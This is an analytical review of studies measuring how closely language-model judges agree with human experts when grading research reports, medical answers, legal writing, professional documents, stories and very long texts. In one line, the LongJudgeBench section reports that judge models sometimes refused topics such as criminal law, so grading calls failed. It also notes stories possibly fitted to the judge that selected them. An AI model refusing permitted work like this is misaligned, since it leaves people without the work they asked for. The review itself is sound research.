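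(The rankings in the table give a tau of 0.47 with Elicit and 0.80 without it. The reported values may be averages of the development and test questions, because no single ranking of six systems without ties can give exactly 0.40.)

The experts often found the claims in Elicit's reports confusing. The researchers also suspect that they spoiled these reports by converting all reports to the same format, which they did to hide which system wrote them. If so, the low human ratings were unfair to Elicit. But the judge graded the same converted reports and ranked Elicit's second, so it still had an important flaw, which was failing to detect that a text was hard for people to follow. The results without Elicit help identify the cause of the disagreement, but the results with it better indicate how the judge would handle an unfamiliar system.

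### Rating each metric separately

The expert's overall preference was a poor test of the individual metrics. The table shows how often the judge's score for each metric agreed with the expert's overall preference, and how often it agreed with the expert's own rating of that metric.

| Judge's score | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same metric | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: same metric |
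|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall score | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

On answer recall, the judge agreed with experts more than twice as often when the experts assessed how fully a report covered what they expected as when they said which report they preferred. Agreement with their preferences was low because an expert can prefer a report that covers fewer points.

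Experts also differ in what they prefer. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and recall, while another's depended more on citation recall. Ratings of organisation, flow and background, which none of the four metrics covers, also influenced preferences to varying degrees. When a metric disagrees with overall preference, the judge may have scored it badly, or the expert may care more about something else. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a separate rating of that metric.

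The gain is much smaller for the overall score, less than two points in both settings, and citation precision didn't improve among near-experts. The citation results were weak partly because the experts and the judge had checked different claims. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked. They agreed with the judge on 69% of claims and 75% of citations. In 85% of the disagreements about claims, the judge accepted the claim as fully supported and the researcher didn't. Sood and colleagues found the same leniency in checks of meeting minutes.

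### Near-experts and deep experts

The judge's overall score matched near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs and deep experts' preferences on 57.3%. Tau-b for individual reports was 0.50 with near-experts and 0.25 with deep experts. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a judge can stand in for a researcher with general knowledge of a field, but not for someone who knows the exact topic.

This is plausible, because a specialist may know that a widely cited result failed to replicate, or that a report leaves out the paper everyone in the area relies on. A list of points pooled from other reports is unlikely to include either fact.

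The evidence is weak, though. The percentages amount to 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if all the pairs were independent, which they aren't, because each session contributes three. The settings also used different questions, and the mathematician took part only as a deep expert. Elicit was missing from the deep-expert setting, which should have raised agreement there, so the true gap may be wider than measured. But deep experts agreed with the judge more than near-experts did about relevance, and slightly more about recall.

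A second experiment gives stronger evidence that expertise matters. The researchers took the reports with the largest disagreements and showed experts 151 passages whose relevance they and the judge had rated differently, along with the judge's reason if there was one. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their original answer only 15% to 17% of the time, but near-experts switched to the judge's answer significantly more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Experts who know less about the topic are easier to persuade, whether or not the judge is right. This adds to doubts about HelloEval's 92.8% approval rate, since those raters also saw the judge's reasons.

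Which experts to hire depends on who will read the reports. The near-expert figure may be more relevant for a tool aimed at students. A company that wants to replace a specialist's literature review should have specialists grade the reports and, ideally, write the questions.

### Other benchmarks for research reports

Hwang and colleagues found 17 benchmarks for research reports, 12 of which compare the automatic grades with human ones. Six of the 12 use preferences between pairs of reports: ScholarQA-CS2, OpenScholar, DeepResearchGym, DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch-ReportEval and ResearchQA.

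| Benchmark | Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | 4 | not given | 61.1% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |

These figures are not a ranking of judges, because the benchmarks use different questions and metrics. DeepResearchGym, for example, reports kappa, and a kappa of 0.72 would be about 86% agreement if there were two equally common verdicts. The rules for ties alone can also change a figure by many points.

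The choice of systems matters just as much, as it did on MT-Bench. Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for parts of their own data.

| Systems included | Between experts | Judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One good, one middling and one poor | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

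Agreement between the judge and the experts ranges from 43.4% to 83.7%, even though the judge, the experts and the rating method are the same in every row. Most developers are choosing between two strong systems, as in the first row, where the judge did much worse than another expert.

### Medical answers and clinical notes

Medicine has more studies, but many do not measure the judge against a doctor in a way that allows comparison with other work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies and compares results on three measures.

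| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson or Spearman) | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Share of verdicts that agree | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The low correlations come mostly from counselling and from clinical texts rated on several qualities. GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings on counselling replies rated for five subjective aspects of safety. For GPT-4's grades, the correlation was 0.92 on a task modelled on practical exams for medical students, in which the grader checks specific skills. Verdicts also agreed less often for counselling (73%) than for checking 13,290 separate statements in summaries of hospital stays (89%).

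The medians probably overstate how closely the judges match human raters. Researchers whose judge did badly have less reason to publish, and a study with many results can contribute its best one. The highest correlation, 0.94, was for one of five qualities in a test of psychological safety. In another study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is a very lenient test, since a judge has more chances to match someone when the experts disagree.

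Judges can also look reliable because a test contains few errors. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people about medical concepts in their original form (a kappa of 0.78), but poorly after researchers altered them (0.24). The second figure is more worrying because the main reason to grade medical text is to catch mistakes. On summaries of patient records, judges were bad at detecting invented content and repetition, and some of their scores followed expert ratings less closely than did BERTScore, an automatic metric that measures how similar the words in two texts are in meaning.

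*Beyond the Individual* (2026) reports closer agreement for notes based on a patient's first interview. Licensed physicians and a language model judge used the same three rubrics to score notes that three models had written for 50 cases from each of two datasets. Depending on the rubric, the Pearson correlations between their scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 on one dataset and from 0.63 to 0.84 on the other. The rubrics with the highest and lowest correlations were the same on both datasets, so the differences between rubrics are probably real. The test covered 150 notes per dataset, which is more than most in this field.

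### One criterion at a time in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health and criteria that 262 physicians wrote for grading the replies, such as whether a reply tells the user to seek emergency care. The judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion instead of giving it a single grade, and a program adds up the points that physicians assigned to the criteria.

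OpenAI tested the judge by comparing its decisions with those of physicians on criteria that several physicians had approved. Agreement was measured with macro F1, which averages the $F_1$ scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 and did better than the average physician, measured in the same way, in five of the seven themes.

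This is good evidence that the judge can apply a physician's criterion roughly as a physician would, but weaker evidence about the total score. Two physicians could agree on every criterion and still prefer different replies if one gives a missing warning more weight than its assigned points. HelloEval had a similar gap between answering checklist questions and predicting the overall grade.

### German exam answers

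Legal writing is a hard test for a language model grader because lawyers grade the same text so differently. In an earlier German study, 23 graders marked 15 answers to beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale of 0 to 18.

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, built a benchmark from German legal cases that students solve in a fixed form. Students name a rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and only then give the result. The rubric has ten parts worth 100 points in total, 90 of them for the steps of the argument rather than layout and language.

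To check GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, legal experts graded 45 solutions to 15 tasks. Each task had one solution by a person working alone, one by a person using AI and one by a language model. Three experts graded each solution without knowing its origin. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' average, and its decisions had a kappa of 0.60 with theirs.

In the first version of the study, the average of the three graders had a reliability of 0.84, so an error-free judge could reach about 0.92. The judge's 0.76 is some way below that but is still a strong result for single texts. Two judges from different companies also passed a test of whether they could replace one of the human graders, but only on solutions written by people.

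The correlation was lower, at 0.64, on the 15 solutions written by language models. With so few texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.87, so the drop may be due to chance. However, Bavaresco and colleagues found the same pattern.

### The same correlation with a stricter judge

The first version of *BenGER* used an older judge, GPT-5-mini. Replacing it hardly changed the correlation with human graders but greatly changed the scores.

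| | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | Human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human graders | 0.78 | 0.76 | |
| Average for people working alone | 62.3 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| Average for people using AI | 82.2 | 65.7 | 65.4 |

(The first correlation covers only 30 solutions. The judges' averages cover 220 solutions, and the human ones cover the 30 of these that experts graded.)

GPT-5-mini's grades were about 12 points too high for people working alone and 17 points too high for people using AI, which also made AI look more helpful than it was. GPT-5.4-mini's average grades were very close to the human ones.

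An answer needs 50 points to pass. On a larger set of published exam cases, Qwen3-235B, an open model, passed 94% of the time under the first version and 6% under the current one. Besides changing the judge, the researchers removed duplicates and replaced some answers that had been cut short, but they estimate that removing duplicates changed average scores by at most about 3 points, so most of the fall must come from the new judge.

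Nagl and colleagues say that their conclusions about groups of models stayed the same, but individual models changed rank. On the published cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from sixth place to first, and Qwen3-235B fell from seventh to last. A claim that a model "passes" a law exam therefore means little without the judge's name and a comparison with human grades.

### Judgments on appeal

*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has models draft whole court judgments, rather than the exam answers graded in *BenGER*. A model receives the first court's decision and any new evidence, then writes the appeal court's judgment. The 7,351 pairs of first-court and appeal decisions come from Chinese courts, and the real appeal judgments average about 5,750 Chinese characters.

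DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the drafts from 0 to 5 on four qualities. Four legal experts scored drafts for 50 cases, and the Spearman correlations were:

| Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same outcome as the real judgment | 0.770 |
| Reasoning | 0.710 |
| Use of the law | 0.630 |
| Facts | 0.453 |

Yang and colleagues call the correlations strong for all four qualities, but this overstates the correlation for the facts. With 50 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.65. It is not surprising that the grading model did worst on the facts, because checking them means comparing a long draft with a long file, including evidence that may appear only once.

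Correlation is easier to achieve on the outcome, because the rubric gives a 0 to any draft that upholds a decision the real court reversed, or reverses one it upheld. This rule separates many drafts before the grader has to assess any details. Even so, the kappa for predicting reversals was only 0.452, which is low for a yes-or-no question.

### Where legal experts read the rules differently

A high correlation with the average expert can hide a legitimate minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam, each with the question, the official grading rules and a model answer. The rules settled how to grade ten of the answers, and all 29 graders gave those answers similar scores.

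On the other five, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. Twenty-two of the models scored in or near the majority's range, and three scored between the two readings. None reproduced the minority reading, though one came close to that examiner's range without staying in it. Three of the strongest models agreed with each other much more (an alpha of 0.77) than the three examiners did (0.36).

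The models' consistency doesn't necessarily make them more reliable. If the rules allow both readings, a panel of 26 models gives the false impression that only one is reasonable. Choosing the model that best matches the average examiner makes this worse, because it rewards agreement with the majority. With three examiners, that majority is only two people, and a different three might have produced the opposite majority.

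### Other tests on legal documents

Several smaller tests on legal documents report high agreement, but their designs make the figures hard to interpret. For *PLawBench* (2026), three legal experts scored 20 drafted court documents and four models' replies to 20 requests for legal advice. Each expert's scores correlated with the average of all three at 0.84 to 0.88. That average includes the expert's own scores, so even three people with unrelated scores would each correlate with it at about 0.58. The reported range corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56 to 0.67 between two experts. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was the best match for the experts overall but not on drafted documents, and it was one of the four models whose advice it graded.

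*CaseGen* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.750 between a model judge and legal experts on Chinese case documents, compared with 0.375 for ROUGE-L and 0.250 for BERTScore. All three figures are exact multiples of one eighth, which would be unlikely if they were calculated over hundreds of texts. They probably compare a handful of averages, so they are weak evidence of agreement on single documents. The experts also gave slightly higher scores than the judge on two of the tasks, so model judges are not always more lenient than human raters.

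*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the written exam for members of the Polish body that hears disputes over public contracts. The official committee and GPT-4o both marked the answers, and GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o gave every answer a higher score than the committee did. Their scores for style and language were close, but GPT-4o accepted bad arguments in good prose even though it had the correct analysis. It rated the use of legal provisions and the logic very highly and overlooked many of the weaknesses that the committee had listed. The sample is very small, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

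### Documents from other professions

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, extends this kind of testing to 44 occupations. Its tasks require professional work such as reports, spreadsheets, slides and legal documents. Experienced people from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's. OpenAI also built an automatic grader to make these comparisons. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while those graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

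A gap of five points is small enough for the grader to be useful for quick checks during development. OpenAI still described it as experimental and less reliable than experts, and did not use it to replace them. That was sensible, because the grader could be much worse than its average in some of the 44 occupations, and a professional document often fails because of one error that only a specialist would notice.

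## Agreement on stories and essays

Unlike a summary, a story has no source that a judge can check it against. It can also be dull without containing any errors. Much of a story's value comes from differing from other stories, which is hard to turn into a checklist question. Careful readers are especially likely to disagree about how good a story is.

Published results range from very close agreement with human raters to little better than guessing. Feng and colleagues reported one of the strongest results, a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings for HoWToBench. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 language-model judges picked the same text as trained raters in 53.9% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The judges in *Beyond Correctness* were mostly newer than those used for HoWToBench, so the difference in agreement must come mainly from the tests.

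### How Tree of Writing builds a score

Tree of Writing, the weighted scheme that produced the 0.93, grades content, format and overall impression. It divides content and format into separate qualities, and a language model weights the qualities within each to suit the prompt. A judge then scores most qualities from 1 to 10 by comparing the text with a reference, usually by a professional writer. Scores of 1 to 4 mean worse than the reference, 5 to 7 comparable, and 8 to 10 better. A program checks headings and lists and scores them 0, 5 or 10.

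The weights and scores below are invented, for a short story.

| Branch | Leaf | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Opening and ending | 0.10 | 6 |
| Content | Language | 0.35 | 7 |
| Content | Logic | 0.20 | 5 |
| Content | Emotion | 0.35 | 6 |
| Format | Plot | 0.50 | 6 |
| Format | Paragraphs | 0.30 | 7 |
| Format | Headings and lists | 0.20 | 5 |
| Impression | none | 1.00 | 7 |

Content comes to 6.15, format to 6.10 and impression to 7. Each branch then counts in proportion to its number of leaves, with impression counting as one:

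$$\frac{4 \times 6.15 + 3 \times 6.10 + 1 \times 7}{8} = 6.24$$

The judge's impression makes up only an eighth of this grade, but on prompts that came with an outline, it alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the human ranking of models, compared with 0.85 for the whole tree.

### What the 0.93 measures

The 0.93 is a system-level correlation across only nine models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.99. When the task was to fill in missing paragraphs, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking, the same as Tree of Writing. A high system-level correlation is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise good prose.

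Agreement was much weaker for single texts. Feng and colleagues compared five judges with the human raters and describe the correlation for GPT-4o, the judge used for the 0.93 result, as "very poor". DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human ratings. The judges' scores all correlated with each other at more than 0.5, so the judges seem to share preferences that the raters don't. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in earlier work on stories, with high correlations when ranking systems and moderate to weak ones for individual stories.

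The choice of judge also affects the ranking of models. On a sample of 300 texts or prompts, Tree of Writing had a system-level correlation of 0.75 when the judge was a DeepSeek model and 0.72 when it was Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a small English test with 17 prompts, its correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.81 for a plain rubric.

The human ratings were unusually consistent for creative writing. Two trained annotators' scores for the same text correlated at 0.87, with a kappa of 0.71. The five annotators who agreed best with the others rechecked all the ratings, which may have raised these figures. In the comparison of judges on single texts, the human figures were lower, with a correlation of 0.67 and a kappa of 0.56. Training probably makes raters more careful, but it also teaches them a common standard that untrained readers may not share.

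### Damaged texts

Feng and colleagues also damaged 50 model-written texts and graded them again. The table compares Tree of Writing with a judge that chose its own criteria. Before the texts were damaged, the average scores were 5.41 from Tree of Writing, 6.82 from the other judge and 24.66 from BLEU.

| Change to the text | Tree of Writing | Judge with its own criteria | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
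| Up to three passages deleted | -0.36 | -0.06 | -7.27 |
| Up to three paragraphs repeated | -0.49 | -0.30 | +4.23 |
| Turned into a comment | -0.30 | +0.08 | +0.97 |
| Turned into a letter | -0.31 | +0.04 | +1.21 |
| Turned into an official document | -0.97 | +0.20 | -1.56 |
| Turned into a poem | -0.62 | +0.82 | -8.50 |

When the judge chose its own criteria, its scores barely changed if passages were missing and rose if the text had been turned into a poem, even though the prompts asked for something else. It may have chosen criteria that suited a poem. Tree of Writing makes this less likely because it sets its weights from the prompt and gives the judge a reference text in the right genre.

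Tree of Writing's scores moved in the right direction when texts were damaged, but nobody rated the damaged texts, so the test can't show whether the scores moved far enough. Deleting up to three passages lowered scores by 0.36 points, about a quarter of the gap between the best and worst models' averages on the full benchmark.

### Pairs that differ mainly in taste

*Beyond Correctness* introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired texts meant to differ in creativity, style and emotional effect but not in correctness. Twenty models each wrote five responses to prompts in 51 categories, including stories, poems, scripts and speeches. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt.

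Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored responses from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish). The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least 1, and the lengths were not very different. This produced 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) later used 263 of them to test judges on long texts.

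The team also tested reward models, which developers train on people's preferences to score the output of other models. Some give a score directly, while others write out their reasoning first. The table shows how often each grader chose the annotators' preferred text.

| Grader | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 14 judges, average | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 48.1% | 42.0% |
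| Four direct-scoring reward models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Three reasoning reward models, average | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Best reasoning reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 81.8% that the paper highlights for reasoning reward models is the score of the best of three models, in the language where it did better. Another model of the same size and type scored only 56.8% in English. Reasoning can't fully explain the high score, since o3 also reasons before answering and did worse than most of the judges that don't.

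The paper also describes the judges' average as indistinguishable from chance, but that average hides real differences between them. With 600 Chinese pairs, a judge that guessed would usually score between 46% and 54%. o3 scored 42.0%, reliably below that range, so its choices must have depended on differences between the texts, with a tendency to pick the ones the annotators had not preferred. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges chose the annotators' favourite less than half the time, though there seem to have been only about 23 such pairs.

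Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the instructions. The annotators had detailed standards for each genre and were told to mark down rigid templates, such as a subheading on every paragraph. The judges were told only to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. The test would have been fairer if the judges had received the same guidelines as the annotators.

The texts were also only partly matched by length. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at about 962 and 792. A grader that favours longer texts could therefore have gained some accuracy without any literary judgement.

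### What a reference adds

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *RAVEL* that a reference helped their judge more than anything else they gave it. This might be less expected for stories than for legal answers, since a good story can be completely different from the reference. They had GPT-5.2 score pairs of texts that 36 trained annotators had also rated, and counted how often it put them in the same order as the annotators did. They then removed one part of the judge's prompt at a time.

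| Prompt | Fill in a gap | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the list of qualities | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

For texts written from scratch, removing the reference lowered agreement from 92% to 56%. With only 50 prompts per task, the 56% has a margin of error of about 14 points, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. One plausible reason for it is that a reference shows the judge how good a text on the subject can be, even if another good text would look quite different.

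References mattered less for ranking models than for grading single texts. When Feng and colleagues removed them from Tree of Writing in HoWToBench, its system-level correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.71 with the DeepSeek judge and rose from 0.72 to 0.75 with Gemini. Averaging probably hides many of the extra mistakes that judges make on single texts without references.

The 92% is hard to achieve in ordinary use, because both benchmarks started from existing texts, mostly by professionals, and worked backwards to the prompts. Someone who asks a model for a new story has no such text to use as a reference. A model-written reference may be a partial substitute. With the DeepSeek judge, Tree of Writing matched the human ranking slightly better when the references came from o3-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when they were the benchmark's own. With Gemini as the judge, references from those two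 models made the match much worse.

### Professional writers and other readers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five sets of paired texts, four with preferences based on expert judgments and one with votes from Chatbot Arena. They tested existing graders and a small model they had trained on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and experts' edits of them. The table shows how often each grader chose the preferred text.

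| Pairs | GPT-4o | o3 | Trained on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing and AI writing | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% |
| Texts of 1,500 to 3,000 words | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| Two human writers | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Votes from Chatbot Arena | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Average | 40.9% | 64.3% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o scored 7.5% on pairs that matched human writing with AI writing. Reversing all its verdicts would have given 92.5%, so it could distinguish the two very well but preferred the AI writing. The trained model's near-perfect score on the same pairs is weak evidence that it can judge quality, because a commercial detector of AI text scored 100%. On pairs by two human writers, where there was no AI text to recognise, the trained model did no better than o3.

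The highest agreement for an ordinary judge was 85.4%, which o3 reached on the longest texts. This is encouraging for long-form grading, though it comes from only 144 pairs. Most texts in the other expert sets had 200 to 400 words.

Experts and lay readers can also have opposite preferences. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 experts and 131 lay readers to compare trained writers' imitations of 50 acclaimed authors with imitations by language models. When the models worked from prompts, the experts preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases. After the models were further trained on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version in 62% of cases. The lay readers consistently preferred the AI versions.

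A judge that always picked the AI version would therefore have agreed with the experts about 17% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that a judge's scores for novelty matched the preferences of both experts and crowd workers, but its scores for whether expressions made sense in context matched only the crowd workers' preferences.

A judge model can overrate AI writing even compared with readers who are mostly not experts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected creativity ratings from 115 people for 100 human-written and 100 AI-written short stories. The readers' average ratings, 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories, did not differ significantly. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and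 every AI story a 5. The researchers call this self-preference, but Llama had written none of the stories, so "a preference for AI writing in general" is a better description.

On the human-written stories, Kendall's tau-b between the judge and the readers was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge is an older model, and the human ratings were also weak because each story had only 2.2 ratings on average. Over 90% of the readers were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in Italian translation, so some probably rated different wording from the judge.

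### Recent judges and small differences

Newer judges can match human ratings of a story's structure about as well as another person would. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 200 stories on four qualities, including logic and completeness. Its average Spearman correlation with the median of three annotators was 0.44, compared with 0.40 between a single annotator and the median of the other two. By the calculation used earlier for GPT-5, a fourth annotator would also reach about 0.44, and an error-free judge would reach about 0.77.

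Automatic judges seem to match human raters less closely on style than on overall quality. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.55 between an automatic judge's overall scores and human ones, but only 0.38 for style and creativity. The sample was only 15 stories, so the confidence interval for the 0.55 is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.83.

In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini rate suspense in stories and humour in stand-up routines from 0 to 100 after each segment. Ten native English speakers did the same. The model's scores broadly followed the readers' average. But when its scores for two points in the same text differed by less than 10, they were a poor predictor of which point the readers had found more suspenseful or funnier.

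Readers disagreed so much that a direct comparison would have been too expensive, so the researchers used this judge to show that their writing method produced more natural patterns of suspense and humour. The same judge had picked the best of six drafts at each step of the writing, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the stories to the judge.

A model's scores predict which of two texts people will prefer more reliably when the gap between the scores is larger. Nine professional writers ranked texts that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's trained model had scored from 1 to 10. A writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

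A judge that grades by different criteria than human raters can disagree with them even when the human scores for two texts are far apart. In WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6, yet most judges did little better than guessing.

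## Very long documents and what misleads the judge

The stories and essays in these tests are at most a few thousand words long, while a research report can be several times as long. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* tests judges on such documents with LongJudgeBench, a collection released in June 2026. Its texts average 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 English words, compared with fewer than 200 tokens in MT-Bench and RewardBench.

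### LongJudgeBench

The collection combines six datasets with human labels, mostly from people trained in the subject or the task.

| Texts | Number | Median tokens | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, as plain text | 200 | 9,605 | three experts score each report |
| Research reports, in their original layout | 640 | 9,610 | two annotators score each report |
| Surveys of computer science topics | 164 | 35,949 | two experts rank four surveys per topic |
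| Creative writing | 526 | 2,179 | the preferred text in each pair |
| Long chains of reasoning | 316 | 1,693 | whether the final answer is right |
| Medical reviews | 120 | 4,516 | eight graduate students compare pairs for insight |

The average length is a little misleading because more than 40% of the texts come from the creative-writing and reasoning sets, which have the shortest texts.

Seven models served as judges, in eight configurations because Qwen3-32B ran both with and without reasoning. Each configuration was tested with a plain prompt, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both a rubric and a reference. The researchers converted scores and rankings into pairs, and accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge put in the same order as the human raters. For the chains of reasoning, accuracy is the share of answers that the judge correctly labelled right or wrong.

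Accuracy averaged 56.4% over all 32 combinations. Qwen3-Max with a reference did best, at 67.4%, but that figure excludes creative writing, which had no references. The table shows the percentage accuracy for each kind of text, averaged over the eight configurations from the published results.

| Texts | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 55 | 71 | 63 | 70 |
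| Research reports, original layout | 42 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Surveys, structure | 55 | 62 | 61 | 49 |
| Surveys, content | 58 | 49 | 54 | 53 |
| Creative writing | 58 | 58 | | |
| Chains of reasoning | 55 | 55 | 82 | 78 |
| Medical reviews | 52 | 48 | 50 | 50 |

References help less with most documents than their average benefit suggests, because most of that benefit comes from the chains of reasoning, where the judge only has to compare a final answer with the correct one. On the other five measures, a reference raised accuracy by an average of about 2 points. Rubrics helped a lot with plain-text reports but made judges worse at assessing the content of surveys, and adding a rubric when the judge already had a reference often lowered accuracy.

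The researchers describe the 56.4% as only slightly above a chance level of 50%, but the true chance level is lower. When the human raters score two reports equally, a judge is right only if it also calls a tie. Calls that fail count as errors too. If people tie on a share $t$ of the pairs and a share $f$ of the calls fail, a judge that tosses a coin and never calls a tie has an expected accuracy of

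$$\frac{(1-f)(1-t)}{2}$$

With 20% ties and 5% failures, guessing would score 38%, so the 42% for reports in their original layout may be better than chance. The creative-writing pairs contain no ties, so the 58% there is close to chance.

Calls failed when a prompt was too long for the judge or when the judge refused the topic, as sometimes happened with criminal law. Four surveys together average about 115,000 tokens, even without a reference. But failed calls probably don't explain the worst results. With a reference, GPT-4o-mini tended to rank the surveys' content in the reverse of the experts' order, with a Spearman correlation of -0.57.

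Reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%. Accuracy rose on reports in their original layout (from 38% to 46%) and slightly on creative writing, but fell by about 15 points on the structure of surveys and 17 on their content. The survey prompts are also the longest, so the model may have run out of room to reason.

Longer texts were harder to judge in some datasets but not in others. The researchers divided each dataset into four equal groups by length and compared the accuracy of four of the stronger judges across these groups. Accuracy generally fell with length for surveys, chains of reasoning and reports in their original layout. For plain-text reports it peaked in the second-shortest group, and some judges did better on longer creative texts. The groups also differ in ways other than length. For example, longer chains of reasoning probably belong to harder problems.

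Length can still hide a poor answer from the judge. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst in Gaussian, a chemistry program, when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered the program's commands and other general topics. It had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. The judge also gave 8.85 to a report that confused two of Anthropic's technical features, while the human score was 5.37. The judge may score everything higher than people do, so these gaps don't measure its mistakes exactly.

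Stronger judges would probably improve some of these results more than others. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on short texts. On JudgeBench, where one answer is correct, GPT-4o chose it 67% of the time and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, the same two judges scored 83% and 85%. Newer judges are much better at checking facts and reasoning, but hardly better at predicting which answer people prefer.

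### The order of the texts

When a judge compares two texts, suppose $d$ is how much it prefers text X to text Y on their content, and $b$ is a bonus for whichever text comes first. The probability that the judge picks X is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}} \text{ if X comes first,} \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-b)}} \text{ if X comes second.}$$

If the bonus a text gets from its position is larger than the judge's preference for the other text, swapping the two changes which verdict is more likely. Position therefore matters most when the texts are close in quality.

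In the LongJudgeBench tests, researchers swapped the order of the texts and counted how often each judge picked the same position both times. On creative writing, the rate ranged from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On medical reviews, it ranged from 21.1% for Qwen3-32B without reasoning to 55.6% for GPT-5.2.

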